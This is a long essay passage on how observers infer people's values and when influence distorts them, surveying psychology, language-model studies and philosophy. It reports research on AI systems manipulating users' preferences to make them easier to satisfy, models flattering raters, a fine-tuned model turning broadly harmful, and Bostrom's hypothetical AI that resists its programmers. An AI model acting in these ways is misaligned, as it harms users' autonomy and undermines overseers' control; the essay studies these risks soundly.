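The theorem is about behaviour, so an observer might still learn more from the process that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann explore this possibility using the example of a hand of poker.

Alice holds two kings. With the cards on the table, they give her a full house, and only a player holding the other two tens can beat her. Her opponent Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently. She could fold and let him take the pot, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands.

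Suppose Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. She may want money and, judging by the odds, expect to win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by flattering him with a large pot and, judging by his confidence, expect to lose. Her reward function in the second case is the exact negative of the one in the first, yet both lead to the same call.

Now suppose that Alice is a computer program and the observer can read her code. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both versions call here, but the code seems to make clear which Alice wants money and which wants Bob.

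Alice's poker program shows what she wants only if its parts mean what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" could hold some other number, and a human brain has no labels. An observer could instead watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. If she folds a winning hand, she probably doesn't want the money, assuming she is trying to get what she wants. An anti-rational Alice, who acts against her own wants, would also fold if she loved money.

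Scanning Ana's brain would raise the same difficulty. If researchers found a pattern of activity that appeared whenever she thought about the ward, they would have to decide whether it reflected longing or dread. They could check whether the same pattern appeared when people were enjoying themselves, but they would already have to be able to recognize enjoyment.

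## How well people and language models read values they do not hold

The manager who wants cheap cover is supposed to be able to infer what Ana values without caring about her. Psychologists have tested a similar ability by studying people who care unusually little about others and people who reject one another's values.

### People with little concern for others

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes callousness, manipulativeness and impulsiveness. People have these traits to different degrees, and clinicians in prisons rate the traits with a scale called the Psychopathy Checklist. A common view is that highly psychopathic people lack sympathy but understand others normally, and that this understanding lets them manipulate people.

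*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies, with 7,463 people in total, to test this view. Participants did tasks such as spotting a social blunder or choosing the word that best describes the look in someone's eyes. People with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse (correlation −0.126). If both scores follow a bell curve, about 54 per cent of people with above-average psychopathy scores would do worse than average on the tasks, compared with 46 per cent of people with below-average psychopathy scores. The correlations for schizophrenia are about four times as strong.

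The deficit was similar for thoughts and for feelings. It remained when Song and colleagues counted only tasks that require people to separate their own view from someone else's. In samples from prisons and psychiatric institutions, where psychopathy is most common, the correlation was −0.107, with a margin of error from −0.237 to 0.023. These results are consistent with a modest deficit or with none.

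A study needs about 388 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect this small, and the median study in the meta-analysis had a 22 per cent chance. *Social cognition in aggressive offenders* (Winter, Spengler and colleagues, 2017) compared 29 men who had committed serious assaults with 32 other men. The violent men responded less to videos of people suffering, but their theory of mind seemed intact. With 61 participants, the study was unlikely to detect a deficit as small as the one in the meta-analysis. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy* likewise reports no reliable link between prisoners' psychopathy scores and how well they read eyes.

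A larger meta-analysis, *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022), found that people high in psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations lower than others on affective empathy (feeling what someone else feels) and 0.22 lower on cognitive empathy (understanding what someone else feels). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the high-psychopathy group has more cognitive empathy than about 41 per cent of the comparison group. Antisocial groups showed the opposite pattern, with a larger deficit in cognitive empathy (0.43) than in affective empathy (0.11), so it matters whether researchers select people for callousness or for their criminal records.

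These correlations don't show that caring less makes people worse observers. Callous people may put less effort into understanding others, or children who have trouble reading distress may grow up caring less about it.

One recent study found the opposite. Gillespie and Abu-Akel (2025), in *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, showed 92 healthy adults a film about four friends having dinner and asked what the characters thought and felt. Participants with higher meanness scores made fewer mistakes. But the average meanness score was 44 on a scale that goes up to 57, which is remarkably high for a sample of mostly young women. Scoring the questionnaire in reverse would produce an average like this and would also reverse the finding, so the study is weak evidence against the meta-analyses.

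Most of these tasks are about emotions and beliefs. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tested something closer to values. They asked 109 prisoners to separate acts that are wrong in themselves from acts that are wrong only because a rule forbids them. Prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. But knowing which acts people condemn is easier than knowing what Ana would think of a nurse who leaves to look after her father.

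### Ability and habit

A person may be able to take someone else's perspective but seldom do so. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, tested this in prison with a dot-counting task. The participant sees a room with dots on the walls and a human figure who faces one way and so may see fewer dots. When the two see different numbers of dots, people take longer to report the figure's number and also longer to report their own. The second delay, called altercentric interference, suggests that they keep track of the figure's view even when it's irrelevant.

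Psychopathic prisoners were as good as others at deliberately taking the figure's perspective, but they lacked the usual altercentric interference. Prisoners who showed less of this interference also had more assault charges. Drayton and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people can take another's perspective but are less likely to do so automatically. If the manager is like this, he could work out what Ana wants when he needs her for a shift but fail to notice her exhaustion at other times.

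The dot task may not measure perspective-taking, however. In *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos (2018) asked 49 adults to mark on a line how many squares they saw, and sometimes replaced the human figure with an arrow. The arrow interfered with their answers as much as the figure did, although an arrow has no perspective. Marshall and colleagues suggest that people take the figure's perspective but only follow the arrow's direction. But the psychopathic prisoners may just have been less distracted by which way the figure was facing.

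Imagining someone else's situation doesn't guarantee sympathy. *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (Decety, Chen and colleagues, 2013) scanned 121 male prisoners as they looked at pictures of injuries and imagined them happening to themselves or to someone else. In highly psychopathic men, brain areas involved in responding to pain reacted normally when the men imagined their own injury, but abnormally when they imagined another person's. These men could evidently simulate being in pain, but the scans don't show how accurately they could judge someone else's pain.

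Other motives can partly replace concern. In a 2001 experiment by Kristi Klein and Sara Hodges, women inferred another person's feelings more accurately than men did, but the difference disappeared when the researchers paid participants for accuracy. The manager's budget might give him a similar incentive to read Ana carefully.

### Political opponents

In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012), Jesse Graham, Brian Nosek and Jonathan Haidt tested how well Americans know the values of people they disagree with. A sample of 1,174 liberals, 538 moderates and 500 conservatives filled in a questionnaire about the importance of compassion, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, either for themselves or as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would. The researchers compared these guesses with liberals' and conservatives' own answers.

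Participants correctly judged that liberals care more about compassion and fairness, and that conservatives care more about loyalty, authority and purity. But people across the political spectrum exaggerated these differences, overstating their own side's views as well as their opponents'. Liberals were the least accurate about both groups.

So people misjudged the values they held as well as those they rejected. This may be because the word "typical" makes people think of activists, who hold stronger views than most members of their party. The study tested beliefs about groups, and someone who is wrong about the average conservative could still be right about a conservative neighbour.

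The campaign group More in Common found a similar exaggeration in *The Perception Gap* (2019), a survey of about 2,100 Americans. Democrats and Republicans each thought around 55 per cent of the other side held extreme views, but about 30 per cent did.

In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an ideological Turing test to check whether someone can explain the other side's reasons, which a questionnaire can't show. A liberal would answer questions as a conservative and pass if conservatives couldn't tell his answers from real ones. This is harder than choosing a number on a scale, because he has to know which arguments conservatives find convincing and how they would put them. Passing would show that he could state a value without adopting it. But a liberal who had memorised a few conservative speeches might also pass, so a good test would include questions that the speeches don't cover.

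### Imagining and asking

Simulation theorists would expect people to read someone more accurately when they imagine her point of view. Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley tested this in 25 experiments in *Perspective mistaking* (2018). Participants tried to read emotions from faces and postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, detect lies, and predict which activities their spouses would like. The researchers told some participants to adopt the other person's perspective and compared their answers with those of participants who were not told to.

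Most people in a preliminary survey expected that being told to imagine another person's perspective would help. The instruction did not consistently improve accuracy. Overall, it made people slightly less accurate, and it sometimes made them more confident. Participants who followed it did rely less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. In the last experiment, participants who could talk to their partners about the topics before predicting their opinions became more accurate, while those who only imagined their partners' perspectives did not.

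The experiments show that trying harder to simulate another person doesn't help when the observer has no new information. This is a serious problem for anyone who recommends imagination as a way of discovering values. It's less of a problem for simulation as an account of how people normally think, since participants who weren't told to simulate may already have been doing so. The result fits Gordon's account, in which the observer corrects his starting assumptions only when he gets evidence that they're wrong. If the devoted nurse imagines Ana's evening more vividly, he will probably just imagine more devotion, but she might tell him about the empty flat if he asked.

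Eyal and colleagues scored predictions of people's opinions against what those people said. This method is sensible for opinions about films or holidays, but it would work less well for motives because, as Weber warned, people can hide their motives even from themselves.

### Autistic and non-autistic people

In 2012, Damian Milton, an autistic researcher, proposed the double empathy hypothesis, which holds that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble reading each other because their experiences and ways of communicating differ. Psychologists had long explained autistic people's social difficulties as a one-sided failure to understand other minds. If Milton is right, how accurately people read each other depends partly on how similar they are, as simulation theorists would predict.

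Some early experiments supported him. Rosanna Edey and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction takes two*, asked autistic and non-autistic adults to move triangles to act out interactions such as mocking or coaxing. Non-autistic observers were worse at recognising the interactions when an autistic person had moved the triangles. These observers had no diagnosis that could explain their difficulty, so the study is evidence against blaming such misunderstandings entirely on autistic people.

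In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), Catherine Crompton and colleagues arranged 72 adults in chains of eight, and each person passed a story on to the next. Chains of autistic people kept as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, but mixed chains lost details faster.

In a larger follow-up, *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025), Crompton and colleagues tested 311 people and found no significant difference between mixed chains and the others. People in the non-autistic chains reported better rapport, and rapport improved when participants knew one another's diagnoses. Crompton and colleagues suggest that a more varied group of participants and changes in method might explain why the results differed from those of the earlier study.

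The follow-up still counts against the older idea that autistic people are poor at passing on information. But the evidence that similar minds communicate more accurately is now weaker than it was in 2020. Neither study measured how well people read one another's values, and retelling a story accurately doesn't require that skill, since someone can repeat every detail of a story about a nurse who stays late without knowing why she does it.

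### Language models as observers

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people. OpenAI's GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising characters' false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse on social blunders, where it often declined to say whether the speaker knew that a remark would hurt. When the researchers asked whether the speaker more likely knew or did not know, it answered well, so it had recognised the blunder but been reluctant to commit to an answer.

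Models can also recognise a belief and then fail to use it. In one story from *SimpleToM* (2024), by Yuling Gu and colleagues, Mary takes a tin of crisps to a supermarket till, unaware that the crisps are mouldy. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, usually knew what such characters were unaware of. But it correctly predicted their behaviour only 49.5 per cent of the time, and correctly judged whether the behaviour was reasonable only 15.3 per cent of the time. With reminders to consider what the character knew, these figures rose to 93.5 and 94.7 per cent. Like Drayton's prisoners, the model had an ability it didn't use unprompted. Developers have since released several generations of models, so the size of the gap is probably out of date.

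Values are harder to infer than simple beliefs about everyday objects. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues used people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on topics such as religion, family and politics. They gave models some of a person's answers and asked them to predict others. The best models at the time were right only 55 to 65 per cent of the time, and knowing a person's age, sex and country helped less than knowing their other answers.

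Models predict people's answers better when people tell them more. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a model use each interview to answer a national survey as that person would. The model matched 69 per cent of their answers. The same people matched 81 per cent of their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the model was about 85 per cent as accurate as they were, compared with about 71 per cent when it had only demographic information. This agrees with what Eyal and colleagues found about conversation, although much of the survey covers behaviour and opinions rather than what people value for its own sake.

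A model can also learn from choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model, Centaur, on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in psychology experiments. In most cases, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' models of the same tasks. It predicts what people will choose without stating what they care about, which would be enough for the colleague who only wants to know whether Ana will refuse leave again.

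### Applying evaluative words

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether models could apply words such as "polite" and "rude" in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2021). In one scenario, Eric sees a man running for a lift and holds the door open with his foot. The model had to decide whether Eric showed each of five traits, and it got credit only if it was right about all five. The best model did this for 64 per cent of ordinary scenarios and 38 per cent of scenarios chosen to be difficult. That model was tiny by today's standards, so these figures are a lower bound on what current models can do.

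Jiang and colleagues trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations. People agreed with about 92 per cent of its verdicts on new situations. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as acceptable, and killing one to please your child as wrong. These verdicts reverse like the ones in Kirchin's chocolate example, and Delphi produced them without anyone writing down a rule.

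Neither result refutes McDowell, because both models had already been trained on text in which people explain what they admire and condemn. Delphi also learned to predict what a broad group of Americans would say, from thousands of times more verdicts than Ana's observer has. Someone who wants to know how Ana uses "loyal" needs to learn where her use of the word differs from other people's.

### One model reading another

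Researchers can also test how well a model reads a target that shares everything with it. *How Well Can a Large Language Model Infer the Value Representations Expressed* (2026) describes an experiment in which one instance of a model writes a text that expresses a given value within a certain kind of relationship, and another instance of the same model reads the text and tries to name the value. The researchers tested versions of Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral on four kinds of relationship, in which people treat what they have as common property, take equal turns, follow a hierarchy, or trade at a price.

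All four model families recognised values well overall. They had most trouble with self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, especially between people who treat what they have as shared. For example, a mother who wants power over her family may talk mostly about keeping everyone together.

The two instances have the same training and tendencies, so their success is weak evidence that an observer can read values it doesn't hold. The failures are more informative because they show that even an identical observer can misread a value. But the writer may have caused these failures. A model trained to be agreeable might soften its portrayal of someone who wants power so much that no reader could identify the value. Researchers could check this by giving the same texts to people and to other models.

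### Whether a model's leanings affect its readings

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. The models matched some groups much better than others. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group helped a little, but the imbalance remained. A model that leans towards one group's opinions may therefore describe other people's opinions as closer to that group's than they are. The models may also just have had less training text by the groups they matched badly.

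Shangbin Feng and colleagues separated these explanations better in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They further trained copies of the same small models on either left-wing or right-wing text, then taught all of them to detect hate speech. The left-leaning models were better at detecting hatred of minorities, and the right-leaning ones were better at detecting hatred of white people and men. Only the political text differed, so it must have caused this. Since "hateful" is an evaluative word, the result is direct evidence that a model's training text affects how it applies evaluative words, at least in small models from several years ago.

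Researchers have also tested whether models can pass as members of a group. In *Out of One, Many*, Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, an older model, describe Democrats and Republicans in a few words, as particular partisans would. Readers thought that people had written 61.2 per cent of the model's lists and 61.7 per cent of the lists that people did write. This is an easy version of Caplan's test, since a few words leave little room for mistakes.

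Longer answers can reveal that the writer is an outsider. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson, 2025) compared four models with 3,200 people, some writing as members of their own group and others imitating a group they didn't belong to. For several groups, the models' answers were more like the imitations. The models' answers also varied less than real members' answers did. The researchers argue that one reason is that online text is seldom labelled with who wrote it, so models learn what outsiders say about a group mixed with what members say about themselves. A model trained this way might know what others think of nurses better than what nurses think of their work.

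### Knowing what people value and caring about it

An agent that perfectly understood another agent's values might still not care about them. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. He allowed a few exceptions, such as a mind too simple to represent a complicated goal.

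The argument relies on a distinction between knowledge and goals. An agent uses its knowledge to predict what each action will lead to, and its goals determine which of those outcomes it pursues. More knowledge improves the predictions without changing the goals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make people happy and which decides to put electrodes in their brains. It may understand that its programmers meant something else, but because its goal is happiness, their intention matters to it only because they might try to stop it.

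Some philosophers reply that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. Bostrom can accept this, because his AI can know that people judge the electrodes to be wrong without making that judgement itself. The evidence on psychopathy gives him limited support, since callous people are only slightly worse at reading others. But they can reason from needs and fears much like everyone else's, and the paperclip agent couldn't.

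A different objection is that language models have absorbed the values they report. Bostrom's AI, like the coffee robot of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, has a goal that someone specified separately from its knowledge. A language model learns about kindness from billions of sentences in which people praise it, ask for it and act on it. Developers then use what the model has learned to train it to behave as a helpful character. On this view, such training is unlikely to produce an observer that knows human values but is indifferent to them.

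This is a reasonable point about likelihood, but Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible. It also conflates learning to express a value with adopting it. The same text teaches a model how con men talk, and the model can write as a liberal or a conservative on request, but it can't be guided by all of these values at once. Which values guide its behaviour depends on later training.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave almost none. The examples were unlikely to erase what the model knew about human values, so the experiment suggests that a model's conduct can change while its knowledge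 remains.

But the harm also spread far beyond code, which it shouldn't have done if the model's goals were separate from what it had learned about people. When the user in the examples asked for flawed code to teach a class about security, the same kind of code had no such effect. The effect seems to have depended on what the code implied about its writer's intentions. In this model, knowing about bad intentions and acting on them were apparently connected, even though training could change which intentions it acted on. Researchers could test whether its knowledge survived by asking it to predict verdicts like Ana's before and after the training.

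## What would distinguish manipulated values from a person's own

Training on a few thousand examples changed how GPT-4o behaved. People can also change what another person cares about, so an observer who correctly infers what Ana wants today may still wonder whether someone made her want it.

Suppose Ana, a nurse, used to take all her leave and enjoy it. Then a new manager began each morning by reading out the names of nurses who had been away and the number of shifts their colleagues had covered. At first Ana declined leave so that she wouldn't hear her own name. Three years later she doesn't want any, and she thinks a little less of nurses who do. While the pressure worked only through her beliefs, she would have taken leave if a manager she trusted had promised not to name her. Now that promise would make no difference, because she no longer stays at work to avoid being shamed.

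Most people would call this a distortion, but it is hard to say why. Other people influence everyone's values, and parents use shame to teach children not to be cruel. We can't tell from the value itself either. If Ana had lost interest in holidays after months of sitting with dying patients, she might want exactly what she wants now, and people would probably say she had grown. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which is about training AI systems on moral judgements that shift over time, concludes that developers need to know what caused a change before they can decide whether to respect it.

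Some definitions assume we can tell which values are a person's own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) classifies conversations with AI models and counts it as distortion when a model changes a user's moral judgements in ways that don't reflect the user's "authentic values". To apply this to Ana, an observer would already have to know whether her authentic values are the ones she had before the announcements or the ones she has now.

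### What she thinks of her own desires

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that a person governs herself when she is moved by the desires she wants to be moved by. She can want to have a desire without wanting it to move her. *Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, gives his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that she can understand it, but doesn't want to act on it. An observer who tries to feel Ana's reluctance to rest, without giving up his own holidays, is in a similar position.

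Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes a drug while wishing the craving didn't control him. Ana would resemble him if she picked up the leave form every spring, felt too guilty to fill it in, and wished the guilt would go away. The observer could learn this by asking her.

The willing addict is a harder case because he is glad of his craving, and Ana may be just as glad that she no longer wants time off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), on a strict version of this view such an addict governs himself, however he came to approve of his addiction. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon likewise suggests that a desire can truly be part of someone because of its role in her life, whether or not she freely adopted it.

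Hyun (1999) objects in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that indoctrination can also produce the desires by which people judge their other desires. A manager who shamed Ana out of wanting leave could also have made her proud of not wanting it. Checking whether the value fits the rest of her character has the same weakness. Christman (1991) points out in *Autonomy and Personal History* that manipulators could condition someone so severely that her whole life was coherent but entirely their work.

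Other philosophers ask whether a person can respond to reasons, for example whether Ana would see any reason to go home if she were ill and the ward had plenty of staff. This test can expose indoctrination even when she endorses the resulting values, but someone has to decide what counts as a reason. An observer who thinks rest is important may conclude that Ana can't see a reason that she has considered and rejected. A less demanding test requires only that she can examine her values in the light of her other beliefs and revise them. A manipulator can interfere with that reasoning too, so some philosophers add that she must respect herself and trust her own judgement. This condition is relevant to Ana because a nurse who has learned to feel worthless whenever she sits down may not trust her own sense that she is tired.

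### How she came to have the value

Christman looked at a value's history instead. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions. Applied to Ana, they say that her wish to keep working is her own if:

1. she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had;
2. nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains why she did not resist;
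3. her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Three years ago, Ana would probably have resisted if she had seen what was happening to her. But now she might approve of the change and say that the announcements cured her of selfishness. The second condition is meant to handle this case, because shame can stop people from thinking clearly about themselves. To apply it, though, the observer must judge whether shame clouded Ana's thinking or corrected it, which is what he wanted to use the test to find out.

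In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) admits that irrelevant accidents can affect what someone would have done on reflection. He also describes a man who loves being able to play the piano but hates the way his teacher taught him. If resenting the method were enough to make a value alien, the man's love of playing would not be his own. Ana might likewise resent the manager's methods but be grateful for the devotion they produced.

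People can also choose harsh methods for themselves. Christman argues that for any process you say destroys autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants it to shape her choices. Ana might have asked the manager to read out her name, just as some people pay a trainer to shout at them.

Perhaps how the influence works matters more than whether Ana objects to it. Philosophers discuss a case in which psychologists secretly give a kind woman called Sally a murderer's values overnight. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes "bypassing views", which hold that Sally differs from someone who developed these values himself because hers bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mind. That fits Sally, but the manager didn't bypass Ana's capacities. He used her concern for her colleagues and her ability to judge herself, which a good teacher might also use.

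Secrecy doesn't reliably separate manipulated values from a person's own either. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports the view of Susser and colleagues that people who discover they have been manipulated feel "played". Ana heard every announcement, so she has nothing to discover. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, and describes it as an outsider deliberately changing someone's preferences without permission. This definition covers what the manager did, but also much of what parents do.

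### Values that adjust to narrow options

Suppose that the manager had never shamed anyone but had refused every request for leave, and that Ana gradually stopped wanting it. Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster contrasted the fox with a person who deliberately trains herself to want less, as a Stoic might. The fox's preference changes without his choosing or noticing it, because wanting what he can't have is frustrating.

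Elster also discussed reversibility as a sign of adaptation. If the hospital began approving leave and Ana's interest in it soon returned, she had probably just been making the best of things. Having more options should not make her forget something she had learned about what matters to her.

But suppose a climber loses the use of her legs and slowly comes to love chess. She never planned this, and if she recovered, she might well go back to climbing. Her love of chess looks adaptive in both respects, yet it would be odd to tell her that it isn't really hers.

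Serene Khader objects in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that people who use the idea too freely overlook the agency of those they want to help. A woman who eats less than her husband may know that she deserves as much as he does, but have decided that the food is not worth an argument. Similarly, Ana might give up her leave to get day shifts from her manager because night shifts make her ill. She would still want leave, so an observer who concluded that her values had changed would be wrong.

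Khader's own definition is based on how a preference affects someone's life. A preference should worry us if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, developed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change if the person had better conditions and a chance to think. The chess player's preference doesn't meet this definition. But Khader accepts that the observer needs a view of what a good life includes to apply it. As a safeguard, she says outsiders should work out what flourishing requires together with the people concerned, who often understand their options better than anyone else.

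*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies related ideas from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum to AI. It warns that an AI assistant could do what a person asks while gradually making her less able to change her mind. In Ana's case, this suggests asking both whether she wants a holiday now and whether she could still come to want one.

### Override as regret

Armstrong and Mindermann, who proved that any behaviour fits any values, also formally define overriding someone's values. They add a switch to their model that changes only which policy the person follows. She follows her usual policy unless the switch is on, in which case she follows one that the influencer has chosen and that would be best for someone with a different reward function.

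A change in Ana's policy shows that the influence worked, but accurate information can change a policy too. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the result by her original reward function, R. The regret of an influencer's action a is

Regret(a) = max V_R(b) − V_R(a)

V_R(a) is how well Ana does, according to R, given how she behaves after action a. The maximum is over every action b the influencer could have chosen. An action overrides her reward function when its regret is high.

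Suppose taking leave is worth 5 to Ana and declining it is worth 2. If the manager leaves her alone, she takes the leave and gets 5. If he shames her, she declines and gets 2, so shaming her has a regret of 5 − 2 = 3. But suppose the shaming changes her reward function, so that under pressure declining is worth 5 and taking leave is worth 2. Then she gets 5 whether or not he shames her, and the regret is 0.

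Ana takes leave when nobody pressures her and declines it when somebody does. Three descriptions fit this equally well:

| Planner | Reward function | What happened to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Rational throughout | Changes under pressure | She came to want something else and pursues it sensibly |
| Overridden under pressure | Changes under pressure | The manager took over her choices and happened to steer her towards what she now wants |
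| Overridden under pressure | Stays the same | The manager makes her act against what she wants |

The observer can rule out only the combination of a rational planner and an unchanged reward function, because an Ana with both would have taken her leave whatever the manager said. He needs a further assumption to choose among the other three combinations. Armstrong and Mindermann think any reasonable observer would consider it very unlikely that a person's true reward function is whatever an influencer has just made her pursue. That is plausible for coercive brain surgery, one of their examples, but less obvious for three years of announcements, since people's values often change in that time.

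Their definition also lacks a natural baseline, because it compares the influencer's action with the best one available. A manager who fails to correct Ana's mistakes therefore overrides her too, for example by not reminding her of the deadline for leave if she tends to miss it. But a machine that took control of her mind and made her pursue R perfectly would have a regret of zero. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model doesn't yet include "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

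They also show why a program trying to serve Ana might override her. Suppose it assigns a 99 per cent probability to R being her true reward function, and 1 per cent to a second function, under which her true values become whatever the program makes her want. If it can make her want to stay at work so much that staying is worth 400 under the second function, overriding her has an expected value of (0.01 × 400) + (0.99 × 2) = 5.98, while leaving her alone is worth only 5. The program gains because it chooses the new desire and can pick one that is easy to satisfy.

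Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a milder kind of exploitation, in which a program recommended one video a day to each of 150 imaginary users. Whether a user finished a video depended partly on what they enjoyed and partly on how susceptible they were to tricks such as cliffhangers. One program was given both pieces of information and chose the video each user was most likely to finish. Users finished about 77 per cent of its recommendations. A second program chose the video each user would most enjoy, and users finished about 46 per cent. On a scale where 0 is the value of doing something else, the first program's choices were worth about −2.4 to users and the second's about +3.

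An observer who counted finished videos would therefore think the worse program understood people better. But Gorman and Armstrong decided in advance which features were enjoyable and which were tricks, and nobody has labelled Ana's motives that way.

### Which version of a person should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a person's reward function changes with her state of mind, which an AI system can affect. The paper calls a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

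Their example is Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. If the system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see them all the time. The two versions of Bob disagree about how the system should treat either of them.

Ana's case has the same structure. Suppose it covers ten years, and that by her original reward function a year with leave is worth 5 and a year without it is worth 2. After a year of shaming, a year with leave is worth 1 and a year without it is worth 8.

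- If her reward at each moment counts, shaming her is worth 2 for the first year and 8 for each of the other nine, or 74 in total. Leaving her alone is worth 50, so the rule recommends shaming.
- If her final reward counts, shaming is worth 80 and leaving her alone 50, so the rule recommends shaming even more strongly.
- If her initial reward counts, shaming is worth 20 and leaving her alone 50, so the rule recommends leaving her alone.

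The first result also depends on a scale that we can't infer from Ana's choices. If the later numbers were 0.5 and 4 instead of 1 and 8, she would make the same choices, but shaming would be worth only 38.

The initial rule gives the answer most people would want here, but it would also have stopped Ana from growing. It can even make people miserable by their own later standards. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life. A program that served only his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

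They compare eight rules in all, and find that each one either permits influence people may not want or forbids too much.

| Rule | Whose reward counts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in old values and make the later person unhappy |
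| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at each moment, if the system leaves her values on their natural course | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | Hers at the present moment, ignoring the future | Makes the system less capable and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged | One that somebody judges to be correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
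| Unambiguous desirability | Every one she could have, each with a veto | Often permits only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues say that standard methods of training language models on people's ratings resemble the final rule, because people rate a response after reading it. A response can therefore earn a higher rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

The mathematics doesn't show which changes are distortions. Suppose an older nurse, rather than the manager, had changed Ana by letting her see how much a frightened patient values company. Every number could stay the same, but most people would think the change was good. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence on Bob seem desirable.

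They define influence by comparison with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This comparison is hard to make on a ward, where the other nurses might have grumbled about absences even if the manager had kept quiet. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also uses a baseline, and says that the right one depends on a person's culture and stage of development. It proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. A patient manager could stay within the limit on speed. A limit on the total shift might stop him, but it would also stop the older nurse.

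### Gadamer and Habermas

An observer could also talk to Ana about her value. Hans-Georg Gadamer thought people discover through conversation that their inherited judgements are mistaken. Jürgen Habermas doubted that conversation was always enough, and the two argued about this in essays from 1967 into the early 1970s.

Habermas objected that language is also a means of domination. Suppose Ana and her colleagues have all learned from the manager's announcements what "loyal" and "selfish" mean on their ward. They could discuss leave, understand one another perfectly and never notice a problem, because they would be judging the manager by the manager's own standards. Habermas called this systematically distorted communication. He compared it to a neurosis, which a patient can't cure by talking with friends. A psychoanalyst can use a theory of how such distortions arise to explain what the patient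 can't see. Habermas thought critics of a society needed a similar theory, which in Ana's case might explain how the ward's idea of loyalty saves the hospital money.

Gadamer replied that the critic has a tradition too, which includes the Enlightenment's suspicion of authority. Nobody can question all their assumptions at once, but conversation can bring any one of them into question. Deferring to authority isn't always irrational either, since people may defer to someone because they recognise that she knows more. Gadamer also thought the comparison with psychoanalysis failed, because a patient asks for treatment. An analyst who treats his friends as patients at a party spoils the conversation, and Ana, like those friends, hasn't asked for a diagnosis.

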